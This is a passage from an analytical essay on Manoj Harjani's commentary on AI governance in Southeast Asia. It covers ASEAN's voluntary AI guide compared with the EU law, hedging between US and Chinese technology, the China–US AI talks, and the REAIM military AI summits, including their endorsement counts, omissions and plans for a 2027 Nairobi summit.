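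The idea has other supporters. At a defence forum in Singapore in May 2026, Admiral Giuseppe Cavo Dragone, chair of NATO's Military Committee, said resilience was no longer enough and called for antifragility, according to Daily Excelsior's *NATO military committee Chair pushes ‘antifragility’ doctrine at Singapore Forum*. *Position* recommends antifragility for AI safety, with developers using each new attack to improve a system's defences. The concept may apply better to attacks than to chips, because a developer can test whether a system resists more attacks after an incident than before.

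### Superintelligence

In 2021 Harjani and Teo contrasted fears of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, with a "far more prosaic" reality. Harjani took the possibility more seriously in the 2025 essay. He wrote that superintelligence could cause turbulence that existing rules could not control, and that some forecasts put it only a few years away. He argued that countries will need to prepare in some form now, whatever they think of those forecasts.

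He observed that Singapore had "assiduously avoided" this debate and preferred to deal with problems it could address at AI's current stage. He doubted that this would be enough, but did not say what preparation he wanted. Singapore has had some engagement with the subject by hosting safety researchers who worry about superintelligence, though this does not commit the government to a view or a plan.

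The Centre for Strategic Futures, where Harjani once worked, has criteria that suit such an uncertain case. According to Ho's presentation, it ranks issues by their impact on Singapore, their likelihood and how much they would surprise institutions. Even officials who think superintelligence is unlikely in the next few years would have to rank it high on impact, and a government that has stayed out of the debate would probably be more surprised by it than most.

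## Southeast Asia, the great powers and rules for military AI

Southeast Asian countries depend on AI technology from China and the United States and have little influence over how either country develops it. Harjani has asked what these and other smaller states can still decide for themselves, first in civilian rules and trade and later in military AI. Two middle powers, the Netherlands and South Korea, have led much of the diplomacy on military AI.

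### The EU's law as a model for ASEAN

In *Is the EU's AI legislation a good fit for ASEAN?* (July 2021), Harjani wrote that the objectives of the EU's draft AI law were potentially desirable for many Southeast Asian countries, given growing concern about AI's risks and the rivalry between China and the United States. The difficulty was that Southeast Asia is less integrated than the EU, both as a market and in its regulation, a point for which Law360's *Comparing EU, Southeast Asia Approaches to AI Regulation* (2024), an article by lawyers, cites him.

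The EU can pass a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and a company that complies can sell throughout a single market. In ASEAN, each government would have to pass its own version of the law, and companies would gain less from complying. In *Is Southeast Asia ready for a US-China tech decoupling?* (2021), Harjani called it "unrealistic" to expect ASEAN to follow the EU in making supranational law.

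ASEAN's digital ministers agreed on a voluntary Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in February 2024. The EU had lobbied for stricter rules and sent officials to a dozen Asian countries, according to DW's *AI regulations*. The Guide sets out seven principles for organisations that develop or deploy AI, including transparency, fairness and accountability. A 2025 edition added advice on generative AI, including deepfakes, and put more emphasis on national policy.

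Jose Miguelito Enriquez, a colleague of Harjani's at RSIS, explains in the volume edited by Nachiappan that ASEAN prefers guidance to binding rules partly because its members differ. The six largest economies account for nearly 98% of the region's digital economy, and a rule would mean little in a country that could not enforce it. But Enriquez warns that governments can easily put their own AI ambitions ahead of regional goals when nobody enforces the rules.

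ASEAN members have since begun to take different approaches to regulating AI. No member had yet enacted a binding law specifically on AI, according to a September 2025 brief for NBR, an American research institute. Vietnam then proposed one that regulates AI according to risk, and MLex's *AI governance approaches across Asean are increasingly diverging* contrasted it with Singapore's light-touch approach. Vietnam's National Assembly passed the law in December 2025. A national parliament has therefore brought an approach similar to the EU's to the region. This is consistent with Harjani's point about integration, but it gives companies that work across borders another set of rules to follow.

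### Buying from both sides

In the May 2021 article, Harjani considered what would happen if China and the United States separated their technology industries. He cited research published by the International Monetary Fund, which estimated that key economies could lose up to 5% of GDP. China already had a strong position in Southeast Asia. Alibaba had run data centres in Malaysia since 2017 and in Indonesia since 2018, while American cloud companies served the region mainly from Singapore. Huawei and ZTE were still building telecommunications networks there, although the United States was urging its partners to ban Chinese suppliers of 5G.

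Harjani argued that the governments looking for additional suppliers were not necessarily choosing sides. He expected most countries to remain pragmatic, and so far they have. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google have since invested in Malaysia, which also remains open to Huawei. In Indonesia, Huawei supplied nearly 70% of operators' core telecommunications infrastructure in 2025, yet Indonesians mostly use Western AI services such as ChatGPT.

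Harjani has become less confident that this can continue. In a 2025 essay for Issues in Science and Technology, he wrote that Singapore had long balanced between the two powers, but that doing so now seemed increasingly risky. He noted that China is the most important trading and investment partner for many countries in the region and a reliable source of affordable technology. Indonesia had just joined BRICS, a group founded to counter Western dominance, and Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam were interested. Harjani thought this might mean that the regional order centred on ASEAN was unravelling. BRICS membership is weak evidence for that, since it does not require a country to leave ASEAN. Indonesia may simply have been hedging again.

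In his 2026 chapter for Nachiappan's volume, he wrote that neutrality "seems quaint" given the deep dependencies in the AI supply chain. He added that even choosing one side would have lasting consequences beyond AI. This is consistent with his earlier view of diversification but shows its limits. Having two suppliers protects a country only if one can replace the other. An Indonesian company that uses an American AI model over a Huawei network needs both, so a restriction by the American or Chinese government could disrupt its work.

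The pressure to choose may also increase. Ryan Hass, an American foreign policy scholar, wrote for Fulcrum in September 2025 that US officials wanted Southeast Asian countries to adopt America's whole AI "stack", from chips to models. He warned that pushing too hard could drive these countries towards Chinese technology.

### The China–US talks of 2024

Chinese and American officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for their first talks on the risks of AI. Neither government expected a concrete result. In *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a paper for RSIS, Harjani still welcomed the meeting as a precedent that could help the two countries understand each other and avoid miscommunication.

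Harjani suggested that the United States and China next discuss human control over nuclear weapons. The United States had committed to such control in 2022, and one of its officials had just urged China to do the same. Harjani thought the matter urgent because China's arsenal was growing quickly, from an estimated 350 warheads in 2021 to about 500 in January 2024, though the United States still had 3,708. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but they signed no formal agreement.

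Harjani also warned that the talks could not be kept separate from other disputes. China had used the Geneva meeting to object to American restrictions on its access to advanced AI. He saw a risk that a new Trump administration would suspend the talks, and this risk made forums led by other countries more important.

### Three summits, three documents

The Netherlands and South Korea began one such forum in 2023, the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). They wanted to widen a discussion that had concentrated on autonomous weapons to include other military uses of AI, such as analysing intelligence and supporting commanders' decisions. Each summit has ended with a legally non-binding document that states may endorse.

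| Summit | Outcome document | Endorsing states | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | No | Yes |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 40 in February, 45 by July | No | No |

The table uses Harjani and Liu's figures, except for the later count, which comes from Harjani's July paper for RSIS. That paper puts the first two totals closer together, at nearly 60 and around 60. Support may therefore have grown little between 2023 and 2024, but it fell in 2026 on either set of figures.

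The Call to Action mostly encouraged further discussion. The Blueprint was more specific, and in *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025) Harjani picked out three points that could develop into norms: human control over nuclear weapons, legal review of new weapons, and the governance of data. Legal review is the duty under the Geneva Conventions' first Additional Protocol to check whether a new weapon would break international law. Few countries have the capacity to do this, and AI is harder to review than a missile because it is not a single physical object. Harjani saw little prospect of outside scrutiny of data governance, since governments have no incentive to open their military datasets.

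His main complaint was that the Blueprint contained no guidance on implementation and that nobody had committed resources to it. The third document attracted no more commitment. In its opening paragraph, the endorsing states agree that responsible military AI "can and should contribute to international peace and security" and list its benefits for soldiers and civilians before its risks (REAIM, 2026). Although this commits a military power to little, fewer than half of the 85 states at the summit had endorsed the document by late February.

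Harjani and Liu put this down partly to a delay. Spain held the summit in February 2026 instead of the second half of 2025, and governments lost momentum. US relations with China and Europe had also worsened, and people in Europe feared that Washington might annex Greenland.

Some observers suggested that states needed REAIM less because the UN General Assembly had taken up military AI in 2024. Harjani and Liu called this misleading, since the Netherlands and South Korea had sponsored both REAIM and the UN resolutions. But a government with limited staff could still decide that one forum was enough, whatever the sponsors intended.

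### Norms, treaties and autonomous weapons

A norm is a shared expectation about how states should behave. A state that ignores one may lose the trust of others but breaks no law, whereas a treaty legally binds the states that join it. In *Military AI Governance in 2024*, his January 2025 paper for RSIS, Harjani wrote that enforceable limits on military AI are difficult to impose without binding agreements. He thought the wars in Gaza and Ukraine had already shown an urgent need for arms control.

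Governments have spent about a decade discussing rules for lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. They do so under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. Their expert group adopted 11 guiding principles in 2019, but Harjani identifies two disputes that have held it up:

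- Governments disagree about how to define these weapons, partly because much of what they are discussing has yet to be deployed.
- Some governments would ban only weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, the law that limits how wars are fought, while others want to ban all autonomous weapons.

The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a result. Its mandate is only to draft elements of an instrument, which may or may not be binding, although Harjani describes the group as aiming for a binding agreement.

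Austria tried to get around the consensus rule by taking the subject to the General Assembly, which votes by majority but cannot bind states on such matters. Austria led resolutions there in 2023 and 2024 and held a conference in April 2024. Harjani mentions criticism that Austria was sidestepping countries that want a complete ban. That criticism is puzzling, because majority voting mainly weakens countries that oppose new rules. He replies more convincingly that the expert group is not fully inclusive either, since only parties to the convention can take part.

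One argument for a treaty is that it can outlast a change of government, since a state can leave only by a formal and public decision. In 2023 the Biden administration launched a Political Declaration on responsible military AI, and the endorsing states later formed three working groups. Harjani reports that all this work paused when the administration changed in early 2025.

A treaty can also be useful without the largest powers. China, Russia and the United States never joined the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, but its members have destroyed tens of millions of mines. However, Finland, Poland and the Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave the treaty because they felt threatened by Russia. A treaty on AI would be harder to verify, because inspectors can count mines but a government can copy or change software in secret.

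António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had called for a binding agreement on autonomous weapons by 2026. In January 2025, Harjani thought the prospects were slim. He wrote that managing the effects of military AI might depend on norms if there was no treaty, though he did not treat them as an adequate substitute.

### What the states left out in 2026

After the first summit, the Netherlands set up a Global Commission to help develop norms for military AI. The commission made five core recommendations in September 2025. According to Harjani and Liu, Pathways to Action reflects two of them, on following ethical principles and international law and on ensuring human responsibility through national policies. It leaves out the other three:

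- a legally binding agreement to keep decisions on using nuclear weapons under human control;
- a permanent mechanism for dialogue; and
- a central network of experts to share knowledge and help states build their capacity.

Harjani and Liu were not surprised by the nuclear omission, because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. All of them had voted against or abstained on a 2025 General Assembly resolution about AI and nuclear weapons. This explains why they would reject a binding agreement, but not why the 2026 text dropped the principle of human control over nuclear weapons. The United States had endorsed the previous text, the Blueprint, which supported that principle.

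They explained the other two omissions by cost, since states are wary of new bodies that they would have to keep funding.

### Did smaller states influence the superpowers?

In January 2025 Harjani claimed that REAIM's success had "nudged the superpowers in a positive direction". As evidence, he cited the fact that China and the United States had both voted for a resolution on military AI in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The Netherlands and South Korea had led the resolution. He also noted that more countries had endorsed the Blueprint than the American declaration.

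The votes show that both governments found the resolution acceptable, but not why. It called for a report by the secretary-general and did not limit anyone's weapons, so they gave up little by supporting it. The United States had also launched its declaration at the first REAIM summit, before the forum had any success to build on. The Biden administration may already have wanted such norms and used the summit to promote its own version. The number of endorsements shows which text other countries preferred, but it is not evidence of the superpowers' motives.

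Later events make a lasting influence less likely. China endorsed the first document but not the second, the Blueprint, although Xi was in power throughout. Harjani reasonably cautioned that this did not necessarily mean China opposed it. But neither superpower endorsed the third, and the American position changed with the administration.

Smaller states have had a clearer effect on the UN's agenda. The Netherlands and South Korea led General Assembly resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025. The 2024 resolution led to a report by the secretary-general, and the 2025 resolution led to three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026. Harjani's claims in 2026 fit this record more closely. He and Liu described middle powers as trying to "muddle through" in a "vacuum created by China and the United States".

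### ASEAN's part in military AI

Southeast Asian governments have played a small part in this diplomacy. Of these, only Brunei, the Philippines and Singapore endorsed the Blueprint, and only Singapore endorsed the American declaration. Harjani argued in January 2025 that Singapore was well placed to lead the region because it had co-hosted the Seoul summit and organised the consultation for Asia. Its first challenge would be to persuade more neighbours to endorse the Blueprint. Regional support has instead shrunk. The *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the Philippines and Singapore as endorsers, but not Brunei.

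Harjani also saw a possible role for the ASEAN Defence Ministers' Meeting, as other think tanks in the region had proposed. Its wider version includes China, the United States, India, Japan and other partners, so it could connect ASEAN to the global discussion. In February 2025, a month after his paper, the ministers adopted a joint statement on AI in defence. They called for members to build shared knowledge, partly through their existing cyber defence bodies.

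In the RSIS paper *AI in Defence* (2025), Muhammad Faizal Bin Abdul Rahman, another researcher at the school, proposed more practical steps, such as governments notifying each other before deploying drones near maritime borders or agreeing on a minimum level of human oversight. But the ministers' statement was not a set of rules. That April, ISIS Malaysia noted that ASEAN had yet to begin work on a military equivalent of its civilian Guide. Harjani had expected ASEAN's preference for non-interference to make measures such as legal reviews difficult.

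### Plans for Nairobi

After the third summit, it was unclear whether there would be a fourth. On 19 June 2026 Kenya announced that it would host one in Nairobi on 7 and 8 April 2027. Harjani saw this as a sign that states still supported REAIM, but he argued that the next summit should not aim mainly for another outcome document and proposed three alternatives.

The first was to set up working groups that would write guidelines on specific issues. He had suggested in January 2025 that each co-host lead one, to share the burden. Such groups could handle technical subjects that do not suit the General Assembly, such as how to test military AI systems or how AI affects commanders' decisions.

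He also wanted a permanent forum for companies, which are often absent from talks between governments. This might improve the guidelines, because companies know their systems best, but it would also let them influence rules for products they sell. Harjani and Liu had explained in February that states avoid permanent bodies because of the cost, but in July he did not say who would pay for this one.

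Finally, he proposed expanding REAIM's regional consultations to help more states build expertise. Before the Seoul summit, organisers had held workshops in Singapore, Istanbul, Nairobi and Santiago, where smaller and poorer countries could work out their positions. Harjani argued in 2025 that governments might be more willing to fund work in their own region, where they have more influence. This proposal looks like the most achievable of the three because it builds on existing meetings.

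Kenya's plans are broadly similar. Before Harjani published his proposals, Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, announced the summit and said it would concentrate on putting responsible AI into practice, including through capacity building, as Etyang (2026) reports in *Kenya to host global military AI summit in 2027*. Kenya's Ministry of Defence announced further preparations in the autumn in *Ministry of Defence Steps Up Preparation for REAIM 2027 Summit* (2026).

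Harjani expected two sets of UN meetings to shape the summit's focus. The expert group on autonomous weapons was scheduled to meet in August 2026, before its convention's review conference in November, and the First Committee in October and November.
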